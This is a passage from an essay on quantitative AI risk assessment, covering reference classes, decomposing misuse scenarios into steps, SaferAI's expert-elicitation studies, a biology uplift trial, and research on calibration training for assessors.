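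The class of threatening inventions contains no extinctions, so Freitas-Groff applies Jeffreys' rule. The highest estimate, 6.3%, comes from counting about seven broad categories of invention, and the lowest, 0.6%, from counting about 80 individual inventions. Choosing between years and months poses the same difficulty, but it is much more severe here because nobody can say how many inventions make up a category, whereas a year always has twelve months.

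Freitas-Groff anticipates the objection that each side will pick the reference classes that suit it, which is sometimes called "reference-class tennis". Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that it is useful to know which class a worried or a relaxed assessor has to rely on. Anyone who gives a high probability of extinction, for example, is probably relying on what humans did to other animals. That seems right, and it makes the classes useful for finding out why two assessors disagree. But a range that spans a factor of more than 1,600 does little to refute the claim that the estimates are unreliable.

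Unreliable estimates do not by themselves favour any particular policy. A reader's comment beneath Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that uncertainty weakens arguments against restrictions as well as arguments for them. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a judgement about probabilities. They also recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asks why the policies should not also have to help if the risk is high. They answer in a footnote that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom. This is a principle about government, and someone who thinks governments have an equal duty to prevent disasters will not accept it.

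Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus at the time, argues in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that people who refuse to give a number still use words such as "negligible", which are as ambiguous as the "serious possibility" that Kent's analysts wrote about. She also argues that numbers can be informative without a clear reference class. Metaculus forecasters, for example, gave a Russian invasion of Ukraine a 34% chance in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before it happened. This is a single success, and the event was only weeks away.

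Her own example shows, perhaps by accident, that numbers also let people find contradictions they couldn't find if someone had only said "negligible". She imagines someone who puts extinction from AI at one in a million, gives a hugely disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack a 1% chance, and would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These beliefs contradict each other, because a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand already implies an overall risk of at least 1 in 100,000, ten times the stated figure.

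### Where the argument stops

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their conclusion to existential risk and public policy. They don't object to companies using such forecasts for their own decisions, and they think forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects can be useful because forecasters can build a track record on them.

Their reasons also don't apply to most of the harms that assessors evaluate. AI-assisted fraud, extortion and data theft happen often enough for assessors to count them, at least where victims report them. The $200 million attack is rarer, but it belongs to a class with several recent members. As with asteroids, there are many small attacks and some large ones, so assessors can study how frequency falls as damage rises. Extrapolating from that pattern is less secure than it is for asteroids and needs regular updating, because criminals and defenders adapt.

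Biological attacks have a limited history. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and in 1984 a religious group in Oregon made about 750 people ill by putting salmonella in restaurant salad bars. Assessors can use such cases to estimate a rough base rate for attempts, but no attacker has ever started a pandemic, so they have no comparable rate for an attempt that kills millions. They can still look for a base rate for each thing that would have to go right for the attacker.

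## Breaking a harm scenario into steps

A large cyberattack or a biological attack succeeds only if several steps succeed in sequence. An assessor can estimate the likelihood of each step separately and combine the estimates, a method called decomposition. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises AI companies to map misuse scenarios and identify the stages where a model's help would matter most. This mapping is useful even without numerical estimates. When assessors do assign numbers, the result can depend as much on how they divided the scenario as on what they know.

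### The $200 million question as a chain

If an attack takes three steps, its chance of success is

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2)

If an attacker can try two independent routes to the same step, with probabilities of success a and b, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). For example, if the routes have a 10% and a 20% chance of success, the attacker has a 28% chance of completing the step.

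Many criminals attempt cyberattacks, so assessors answering the $200 million question also need to estimate the number of attackers and how often they try. All the estimates in this table are invented.

| Factor | Estimate | Running total per year |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups that use a general-purpose model against large companies | 50 | 50 groups |
| Serious attempts per group | 10 | 500 attempts |
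| Chance that an attempt gets into the company's systems | 10% | 50 break-ins |
| Chance that a break-in seriously disrupts the business | 20% | 10 disruptions |
| Chance that a disruption costs at least $200 million | 2% | 0.2 attacks |

A rate of 0.2 a year means an 18% chance of at least one such attack in a year (1 − e^(−0.2)), which is within the 8% to 33% range estimated from past attacks. This comparison is worth making every time because it can reveal errors in the chain. If the chain had produced five attacks a year, the assessor would know that at least one factor was badly wrong, since only about one attack of this size has been recorded a year, with or without AI.

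The overall result is very sensitive to changes in the individual estimates, though. An assessor who halves all five estimates gets 0.6%, and one who doubles them gets 99.8%, yet neither assessor's estimate would look unreasonable on any single row.

### SaferAI's method

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the most fully worked-out version of this approach for AI. They work at SaferAI, a French non-profit, and their method goes like this:

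1. Choose scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack, and discard the implausible combinations.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the chance of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate every factor for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI, using incident reports and base rates, and have a specialist review the result.
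4. For each factor, choose a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks for AI models) that measures a relevant ability.
5. Ask experts what the factor would be if a given task were the hardest one that a model could reliably solve, and repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by simulation.

For each factor, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. A computer turns each set of answers into a distribution. It then draws a value for every factor, calculates the total, and repeats these two steps many times. Each run uses only one expert's answers, so the simulation doesn't mix one person's view of the attackers with another's view of the defences.

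Dividing a scenario into narrow steps makes each step easier to match with a benchmark and helps show which stage is holding attackers back. But Murray and colleagues warn that experts who estimate narrow steps may each picture a different mechanism, so that the combined number describes no coherent attack. They advise stopping when an expert can estimate the step, or when the record shows how often the step succeeds but not how it succeeds.

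The method produces expected annual damage, which can't be used to answer the $200 million question. Ten disruptions a year at an average cost of $4 million come to $40 million. The average would be the same if 2% of disruptions cost $200 million and the rest cost nothing, or if every disruption cost $4 million. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates probably understate risk when rare, enormous losses make up much of the total, and they recommend modelling those losses separately.

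### The Cybench pilot

SaferAI tried its central question on one step before publishing the full method. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), Murray, Papadatos and colleagues asked whether a criminal group that had already tricked its way into a large company would manage to create and install working malware. Forecasters in an earlier study had estimated a 25% chance of success without AI.

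The benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, each with the time the fastest human team took to solve it. In a two-hour online workshop, the experts saw five puzzles with solve times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each puzzle, they estimated the group's chance of success with a model that could solve that puzzle but nothing harder, then discussed and revised their answers. Seven experts finished, and the organisers excluded two for misreading the question.

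The remaining five thought that the models of the time raised the chance from 25% to between 30% and 35%. They thought a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to between 40% and 65%. That last range was wide mostly because the two discussion groups disagreed. One reasoned that many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model that could solve such puzzles would help them a lot. The other thought that real intrusions involve many messy, connected problems, unlike the self-contained puzzles used in competitions.

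On the fourth puzzle, discussion brought the experts within each group closer together but widened the gap between the groups' averages from 18 percentage points to 25. The more worried group's raw answers went from 55%, 40% and 60% to 60%, 55% and 60%, while the other two experts went from 35% and 32% to 33% each. If the organisers had run only one group, its growing agreement would have looked encouraging, even though the estimate depended on which experts were in the group.

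Murray and colleagues conclude that more puzzles of this kind would not settle the dispute, because the experts disagreed about what solving puzzles implies for real attacks. Some participants also felt pressure to raise their estimate each time simply because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. An organiser could check for this by shuffling the puzzles.

### Nine models of cybercrime

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the whole method to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. A single scenario could require 50 sets of estimates from each expert. Nine of the 43 specialists approached took part, and they covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. Language models acting as experts supplied the estimates for the other eight.

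The nine specialists disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical model became more capable. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. Still, an organiser with limited time would probably do better to spend it estimating how many criminals will attempt an attack than refining another success rate.

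People and language models could agree on most steps and still get very different totals. In the ransomware scenario, the language models' probabilities were within 6% of people's on average, but some of their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The resulting estimates of how much AI multiplies total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

In two of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk fell when attackers had the AI models of the time. The language models' explanation was that unreliable tools would slow skilled attackers down, which is possible, but some of the fall came from the shape of the ranges. For quantities, the simulation uses a distribution with an average of (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. Suppose, with invented numbers, that damage without AI is most likely $1 million but could be anything from 0 to $20 million. The average is $4 million. If damage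 with AI is most likely $1.5 million and the range is 0 to $3 million, the average is only $1.5 million. The most likely damage has risen by half, but the estimated risk is much lower because the second range is narrower.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* also converts an AI capability into a risk estimate, and it includes a similar warning about its small sample. The paper's median estimate of expected annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

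### Three false numbers among twelve

SaferAI also tested whether a specialist reviewer would notice bad estimates. The researchers gave one cybersecurity expert a scenario with twelve probabilities and the written reasons for them, after changing three of the probabilities. Murray and colleagues report that he challenged all three. He suggested about 60% for a step that the team had estimated at 50% and changed to 85%. For another step, which they had changed from 90% to 25%, he replied that it would not be much of an obstacle.

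This result is weaker evidence than it sounds. The reviewer knew in advance that the scenario might contain false values, and two of his three objections were only that the numbers seemed a little high. Murray and colleagues do not report what he thought of the nine genuine estimates. If he had objected to nine of the twelve values at random, he would have caught all three false ones 38% of the time. The check also treated the team's original estimates as correct, so it measured agreement with the team rather than accuracy.

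### How multiplication goes wrong

Small differences at each step compound into a large difference in the overall estimate. If one assessor gives each of five steps a 50% chance and another gives each 70%, multiplying the steps produces overall estimates of 3% and 17%, which differ by a factor of more than five.

A more serious mistake is to estimate each step's probability without assuming that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose two steps each have a 10% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance of both is 1%. But an attacker who manages the first is probably more skilled than most, and if that raises the chance of the second to 50%, the chance of both is 5%. Capable models can also link the steps, because a model that helps with one often helps with the next.

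The factors outside the chain can depend on each other too. If AI makes attacks more likely to succeed, more criminals will presumably attempt them. For example, two futures might be equally likely, one with 100 attempts that each have a 1% chance of success, and the other with 1,000 attempts at 10%. The expected number of successes is 1 in the first and 100 in the second, or 50.5 on average. Multiplying the average number of attempts by the average chance of success gives only about 30. Murray and colleagues say their method does not yet capture this dependence.

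### Chains that shrink risks and lists that inflate them

In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver described six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. A 50% chance at each stage gave him about a 2% chance overall, but he won. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, used this example when he named the "multiple-stage fallacy". He argued that people who list stages don't raise the probabilities of later stages enough to account for the earlier ones having happened. He said they are also reluctant to give any stage a probability as high as 95%, and they forget routes that bypass the list. As a result, anyone can make an event look improbable by adding stages.

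One surprise does not prove that the 2% estimate was wrong, but an estimate can be too low because it leaves out other routes to the harm. If one chain of steps has a 3% chance of leading to the harm, and four other independent routes each have the same chance, the true probability is about 14%. Murray and colleagues concede that a finely divided model will miss some real possibilities. Standard models of this type include a "leak" term for unlisted causes, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity.

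Estimates of extinction risk are especially sensitive to small changes in the probability of each step. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) multiplies the probabilities of six premises (65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%) to get about 5%. Raising the five lower figures by 15% each (from 40% to 46%, for example) would double the result. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

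The argument for long chains is that unaided judgement is often worse. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment with two groups of professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year, and the average answer was 0.14%. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations, and the average was 0.47%. The second event cannot be more likely than the first, but the added detail makes a more convincing story. Writing out the steps and multiplying their probabilities directly addresses this error.

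Dividing an event into alternative cases, or "unpacking" it, tends to raise estimates of its probability. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler explained that people judge a description by the evidence it brings to mind, and more detailed descriptions bring more to mind. Students put the chance that a random American death had an unnatural cause at 32%. When students judged accidents, murders and other unnatural causes separately, their estimates added up to 53%, even further from the true figure of about 8%. Unpacking natural deaths in the same way raised the total from 58% to 73%, which was closer to the true figure of 92%. But Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that unpacking an event into atypical examples could lower its judged probability.

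Assessors can add a line for "anything else" to cover missing routes, but people underestimate its share. In *Fault Trees*, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) asked people to estimate what share of a car's failures to start was due to each cause on a list. When the researchers removed several major causes from the list, the share given to "all other problems" should have risen from 8% to 47%, but it rose only to 14%. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake.

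An organiser can therefore lower a panel's estimate by splitting the scenario into a chain of stages, or raise it by splitting it into a list of cases, without giving the panel new information. For the $200 million question, asking separately about ransomware, stolen data, payment fraud and other attacks would probably give a higher total than asking about "an attack". It seems sensible to ask some assessors for the total directly and others for the parts and, if the answers differ widely, to look for routes to harm that were left out or links between steps that assessors ignored.

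### Whether decomposition makes estimates more accurate

A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* asked SaferAI's researchers whether estimates built from steps are any better than experts' direct estimates of the annual risk. No experiment has answered this for AI harms, but psychologists have tested decomposition on other topics.

Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong reported the best-known tests of decomposition, or breaking a problem into parts, in *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994). They first reanalysed two earlier studies and found that decomposition had improved accuracy on nine problems where the answer was extreme and people were very unsure of it, but not on six more ordinary ones. They then had 280 people make 1,078 estimates across ten new problems and found the same pattern. On the ordinary problems, decomposition often made the estimates worse.

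If the errors at five steps are independent, the typical error of the product, measured in factors of ten, is √5, or about 2.2, times the error at one step. Suppose an expert's direct estimate is typically wrong by a factor of ten. Multiplying estimates of the five steps will be more accurate only if the expert is typically wrong by less than a factor of 2.8 on each one. People can often be that accurate when estimating the steps for a quantity such as a country's annual sales of camera film, because they know roughly how many people live there and how many own cameras.

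AI harms involve extreme and uncertain values, which favours decomposition. But the tests of decomposition used quantities that somebody could look up, with parts that were more familiar than the whole. The parts of a novel attack may be as unfamiliar as the whole. Results on experts' uncertainty ranges are also mixed. In studies published in 1993, Stephen Hora and colleagues found better calibration after decomposition, while Max Henrion and colleagues found no improvement.

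*Expert Political Judgment* (2005), by Philip Tetlock, describes exercises in which political experts became less accurate after thinking through detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. They gave too much probability to too many outcomes, so their estimates added up to more than 100%. The experts who were most open to alternative possibilities were affected most. Requiring the probabilities of all outcomes to sum to 100% would make the estimates consistent, but they could still be wrong.

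### Replacing a guess with a measurement

Separate steps are useful partly because researchers can sometimes measure one of them. In an uplift trial, they randomly assign people to work with or without an AI model and compare the results. If the chance of completing a step without AI is p, and AI multiplies that chance by r in the trial, the new estimate for the step is p × r.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without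 the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks after the fact and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they did not finish.

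For a comparable step with a 10% baseline, this gives 14%, with a range from 7% to 26%. An assessor should carry the whole range through the chain, since it includes both a slight hindrance and a large benefit. Multiplying also stops working at high baselines, because 55% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, and 2.62 times 55% is more than 100%.

A measured effect for a whole sequence is better evidence than a product of effects for its parts. Applying the 1.4 ratio to each of three steps would imply that AI nearly triples the chance of completing them all (1.42³ = 2.9), but the trial's pooled model estimated a ratio of 1.32 for the three core tasks together, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

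The result covers only some of the steps in a biological attack. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the trial did not measure how many people would attempt an attack. Models and people's skill in using them have also improved since mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating their figures as a worst case.

The trial also provides a rare check on experts' estimates. In a companion study, specialists and superforecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. The forecast for the AI group was clearly too high, since it implied about 21 successes among 77 people and only four succeeded. The forecast for the internet group implied about nine successes among 76 people, and five succeeded, a difference that could be due to chance. The organisers, however, had expected growing cells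 to be hard for beginners, and it turned out to be much easier.

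## Calibration exercises and what they change

The specialists who predicted that 27% of novices with AI would complete the laboratory tasks had to wait for the trial to learn that their estimate was far too high. In a calibration exercise, people get that kind of correction many times in an afternoon by answering practice questions, saying how sure they are, and then seeing how often they were right. Psychologists have tested such exercises since the 1950s. They often change how confident people are, but that doesn't always improve their probabilities.

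### How an exercise works

The consultant Douglas Hubbard's company sells an online calibration course, which Kelly and Mandel (2024) describe step by step in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*. The course takes three to four hours and has two kinds of questions. For a quantity, such as the year of Shakespeare's birth, trainees give a range that they are 90% sure contains the true value. For a statement, such as "Mars is farther away from Earth than Venus", they answer true or false and give the probability that they are right, from 50% (a pure guess) to 100%.

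Trainees then compare each answer with a bet of known odds. An assessor who says she is 80% sure chooses between winning $1,000 if her answer is right and spinning a wheel that pays $1,000 on 80% of spins. She lowers her estimate if she prefers the wheel, raises it if she prefers to bet on her answer, and repeats the comparison until she has no preference. For a 90% range, she tests each limit separately against a wheel that pays 95% of the time, because the range leaves a 5% chance that the true value lies beyond each limit.

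Next she imagines that her answer has turned out to be wrong, thinks of reasons why, and adjusts it. The course also tells trainees to start with absurdly wide ranges and narrow them, since people who start with narrow ranges tend not to widen them enough.

All of this helps the assessor report her own uncertainty, but she can still be 80% sure of things that are true only 60% of the time, and only feedback can show her that. Trainees take six tests with 200 questions in total. After each test, they see the correct answers and a comparison of their confidence with their results.

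### One assessor's ten answers

Here is a shorter exercise with questions closer to an AI risk assessor's work. The assessor and her answers are invented.

| Question | Her answer | Truth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024 | 300 to 2,000 | 233 | Outside |
| Losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024 | $5 billion to $20 billion | $16.6 billion | Inside |
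| Ransomware complaints to the FBI in 2024 | 5,000 to 50,000 | 3,156 | Outside |
| Year of the first major internet worm | 1985 to 1995 | 1988 | Inside |
| Deaths from the anthrax letters of 2001 | 3 to 20 | 5 | Inside |
| The Change Healthcare attack cost UnitedHealth over $1 billion | True, 90% | True | Right |
| California passed SB 53 before the EU passed its AI Act | False, 80% | False | Right |
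| The 1984 salmonella attack in Oregon made over 500 people ill | False, 70% | True | Wrong |
| The MOVEit campaign hit over 1,000 organisations | True, 60% | True | Right |
| An American is likelier to be struck by lightning this year than to be dealt a royal flush in one hand | True, 90% | False | Wrong |

Her feedback might read:

> Three of your five 90% ranges contained the true value; on average, 4.5 should. You were 78% sure of your true-or-false answers on average, but 60% were right. Your Brier score on them was 0.302, which is worse than the 0.25 you would have scored by answering 50% every time. You could try wider ranges and lower probabilities.

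Good feedback would also mention that both of the ranges that missed were too high. She expected far more recorded incidents and complaints than there were, which a count of hits and misses would not show.

Someone can also game the count by giving nine enormous ranges and one tiny one, which gets exactly 90% of them right. Statisticians prevent this with a score that adds the width of a 90% range to 20 times the distance by which it misses the truth. Lower scores are better. The assessor's first range is 1,700 wide and misses by 67, so it scores 1,700 + 20 × 67 = 3,040. A range from 100 to 1,000 would have contained the truth and scored 900.

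### How much of the result is luck

The feedback above is worded with too much certainty. A perfectly calibrated assessor would have an 8% chance of getting three or fewer of the five ranges right. If the assessor's stated probabilities for the five statements were exactly right, she would still have a 30% chance of getting three or fewer correct.

Using all ten questions for ranges wouldn't help enough. An overconfident assessor whose "90%" ranges contain the truth 70% of the time still has a 38% chance of getting at least eight out of ten and appearing calibrated. A calibrated assessor has a 7% chance of getting seven or fewer. With 100 ranges, the calibrated assessor would usually get between 84 and 96 right and the overconfident one between 61 and 79, so an organiser could tell them apart. Ten questions are enough to introduce people to calibration, but not to certify anyone or to decide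 how much weight an expert's estimates deserve.

### What feedback changed in the laboratory

One of the most consistent findings in this field is that people give ranges that are too narrow. In *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, a 1969 study published in 1982, Alpert and Raiffa had Harvard business students give ranges that they were 98% sure of. Only 2% of the true values should have been outside the ranges, but 41% were. After one round of feedback, the share fell to 23%, still more than ten times what it should have been. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) reviewed experiments of this kind in *Calibration of Probabilities* and found that the share was usually 20% to 50%. Narrow ranges would be especially damaging in a simulation like SaferAI's, which draws its values from the experts' ranges and would therefore rarely include the worst losses.

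More practice does not necessarily help. In *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), participants completed 11 sessions of 200 questions, with detailed feedback after each session. They learned a lot, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern. People who improve that quickly have probably learned a simple correction, such as saying 75% whenever they feel 90% sure. The training helped modestly on several related tasks and not at all on two others. About a third of the participants seemed to need no training on some tasks.

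Practice on varied tasks might carry over better to new ones. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a 1961 experiment by Adams and Adams in which eight people practised with feedback on three quite different tasks: estimating the share of blue dots in a pattern, judging general statements, and lifting weights blindfolded. They were then better calibrated on a new task about word meanings than eight people who had received no feedback. A sample of sixteen is too small to be conclusive, but the result is a reason to include more than one type of question in an exercise.

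Learning more about the subject can improve calibration too. In a 1962 study by Stuart Oskamp, also in the review, psychology students used personality test results to judge whether patients were in hospital for psychiatric or medical reasons. In the group that received feedback on its calibration, average confidence fell from 78% to 74%, while accuracy stayed at 68%. In another group, which learned four simple rules for reading the tests, confidence stayed at 78%, but accuracy rose from 67% to 73%. Both groups ended up with about the same gap between confidence and accuracy, but only the second became more accurate.

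### Why the difficulty of the questions matters

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) measured it in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* with 500 questions, such as which of two cities has more people. They defined difficulty in advance by how close the two populations, distances or dates were, with closer pairs counted as harder. This avoided much of the bias that would have come from calling a question hard because many people got it wrong, which automatically produces some overconfidence on hard questions.

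Lichtenstein and Fischhoff compared 12 untrained people, 15 who had received the feedback training, and 8 experts. The experts were psychologists who studied probability judgement, including the two researchers themselves, and two of their research assistants.

| | Untrained | Trained | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 74.1% | 64% | 68.2% |
| Share correct | 68.4% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
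| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.0118 | 0.0055 | 0.0100 |
| Response to difficulty (ideal is 1) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The last row shows the change in people's confidence between easy and hard questions, divided by the change in their accuracy. Overall, participants answered 81% of the easy questions and 58% of the hard ones correctly. An ideal assessor's confidence would change as much as their accuracy, but the trained group's confidence changed less than a third as much as its accuracy.

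All eight experts were underconfident. They knew that people are usually overconfident and apparently corrected for it too much. The trained group had the best calibration score, but Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suspect this was luck. The trained people had learned a level of confidence that suits a test on which they get about 63% of the answers right, and their score on this test happened to be close to that. On an easier test they would have looked underconfident.

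Training assessors on very hard trivia may mostly teach them to be less sure of everything. According to the 1981 edition of the review, training improves calibration "only to a limited extent".

### Why weather forecasters do well

Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration outside the laboratory. Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* that American forecasters could give reliable probabilities for rain and temperature. Lichtenstein and colleagues report United States Weather Bureau data on rain forecasts for three periods ahead, covering the year from April 1967. In a sample of more than 16,800 forecasts for the nearest period, the stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 3 percentage points. The difference was 5 points for the most distant period.

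Earlier forecasters were less well calibrated. In a 1951 study in Salt Lake City, eight forecasters gave probabilities of rain that were too high across most of the scale. The review suggests they did so because people complain more about getting wet without an umbrella than about carrying one on a dry day. Risk assessors may have a similar reason to overestimate risks if a missed disaster would embarrass them more than a false alarm.

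Murphy attributed the later results partly to the forecasters' growing experience with probabilities. A forecaster who makes one rain forecast a day sees 365 outcomes a year, while the $200 million question has only one. But forecasters also work with good data on a process that changes little from year to year, so we can't tell from their record how much of their calibration comes from feedback. Bridge players and racetrack bettors, whom Kelly and Mandel mention as other well-calibrated groups, also face the same kind of problem repeatedly.

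Even the forecasters' calibration depended on how the question was worded. In Hartford, Connecticut, it was unclear whether a trace of rain counted as rain. Forecasts for six-hour periods were very well calibrated if traces counted but too high if they did not. Forecasts for twelve-hour periods were very well calibrated if traces did not count but too low if they did.

### Thirty minutes with an app

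A short on-screen exercise would be much cheaper than a course. Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice tested one on 153 business students, who made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks (*Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, 2023). The more challenging version of the training took less than 30 minutes and was unrelated to football. It modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration and Brier scores.

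The analysis used coarsened exact matching, which sorts people into broad groups by measured characteristics, such as age band or knowledge of the subject, and compares trained and untrained people only within the same group. People without a counterpart drop out of the comparison. Matching can therefore rule out the measured characteristics as an explanation for the difference, but not unmeasured ones. For example, if keener students took the training more seriously and also thought harder about their forecasts, they would do better even if the training were useless.

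If the students forecast the same football games, the same luck also affected all their scores. Learning to be less confident would improve scores in a season with many upsets but could lower them in a predictable one. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the result a proof of concept that needs further testing.

Martin and Mandel (2025) ran a larger test of a similar idea in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*. They asked 610 people in one experiment and 871 in another which of two cities had the larger population. One group learned after each answer whether it was right. Another also received a score based on the logarithmic rule and, after each block of questions, a report on whether they had been over- or underconfident. Neither group's calibration improved. The exercises and tasks differed from those in the football study, so this result doesn't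 refute it, but it makes it hard to assume that any app with a score will improve calibration. Earlier successes mostly involved long sessions, often with an experienced instructor.

### Hubbard's claim and an independent test

Hubbard makes a much stronger claim for his own training. In *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk* (2016), he and Richard Seiersen write that his company has trained well over 1,000 people in half-day workshops. They say that by the fifth test, 80% were ideally calibrated, 10% had improved considerably, and 10% had not improved.

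Critics object that Hubbard has not published the underlying data and that the tests consist of general knowledge questions. The online course tells trainees that they are probably overconfident if fewer than 14 of their 20 ranges contain the truth. But an overconfident trainee whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 75% of the time would still score 14 or more on 79% of attempts. The course does add that calibrated people typically score 17 to 19.

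Hubbard's best evidence from outside trivia is a 1997 test. He trained 16 analysts at Giga Information Group, a technology research firm, and then had them forecast 20 industry events, such as whether Intel would release a certain chip by 1 June. The analysts were close to ideal calibration, while 16 untrained clients of the firm were very overconfident. But Hubbard did not assign the training at random, and the analysts may have been better at such forecasts to begin with because they analyse the industry for a living. All 32 people also forecast the same events, so a few surprises could have affected everyone's results.

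Kelly and Mandel independently tested the online course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. The analysts gave 20 ranges for the populations of large cities and judged 20 statements comparing those populations, first about a week before the course and again after it, usually within a few days. Their ranges were far too narrow before the course and much better afterward. But they were already underconfident about the statements, and the course made this worse.

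Averaged over both tasks, the analysts' overconfidence fell from 21 percentage points to 1 after the course, but that average combines overconfidence on one task with underconfidence on the other. The published averages imply that, even after the course, the analysts' 90% ranges contained the truth no more than about 76% of the time. Analysts who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course lowered confidence in general and did not make analysts better at judging what they knew.

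The study had no untrained control group, and intelligence analysts may be unusually cautious, since their job gives them reasons to hedge. The course also warned about overconfidence far more often than about underconfidence, so a more balanced course might do better.

A general loss of confidence would raise estimates of rare harms, because being less sure that an attack *won't* happen means giving it a higher probability. An assessor whose 90% answers to trivia questions are right three-quarters of the time might sensibly learn to replace her odds with their square root, so that 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (3 to 1). If two assessors applied this correction to the $200 million question, an estimate of 0.1% would become 3.1% and an estimate of 10% would become 25%. The spread between them would shrink from a factor of 100 to a factor of 8, although neither had learned anything about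 cybercrime. If the true probability were 1%, the first assessor would go from 10 times too low to about 3 times too high, and the second from 10 times too high to 25 times too high.

### What an exercise for AI risk assessors should contain

Participants in these experiments were mostly students, volunteers and intelligence analysts, so applying the results to AI risk assessors takes some guesswork. The poor transfer between tasks is a good reason to use questions from the assessors' own field. Royal Dutch Shell did this with its geologists, according to Steven Rieber's *Intelligence Analysis and Judgmental Calibration* (2004). Before the training, sites the geologists gave a 40% chance of containing oil produced it less than 20% of the time. The company gave them files on old sites with the results removed, asked for probabilities, and then told them what the drillers had found. Their later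 forecasts reportedly matched the results well, though there was no control group to show that the training was the cause.

An AI exercise could use old incident files in the same way, with the losses removed, as long as the assessors don't remember the cases. It could also ask about events in the next few weeks, such as whether a named software flaw will appear in ransomware attacks or whether a developer will disclose another break-in by its agents. Organisers could build on existing tools. Open Philanthropy released a general calibration app in 2018, as Muehlhauser announced in *New web app for calibration training*, and the website *Quantified Intuitions* offers themed sets of questions as well as "pastcasting", in which people forecast past events they haven't heard about. The exercise should mix easy and hard questions and report underconfidence as prominently as overconfidence, because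 otherwise assessors may just learn to be less sure.

Ordinary exercises barely test how well assessors estimate probabilities below 1%. A true-or-false format doesn't allow an answer under 50%, and detecting even a tenfold error in yes-or-no forecasts of such rare events takes hundreds of trials.

Asking for known frequencies works much faster, because every answer can be too high or too low by a measurable factor:

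| Question | Her answer | Actual frequency | Too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pregnancies that produce triplets | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 8,000 | 8 |
| Americans struck by lightning in a given year | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1.2 million | 12 |
| Ransomware complaints to the FBI in 2024 about attacks costing $200 million or more | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 1,600 | 16 |
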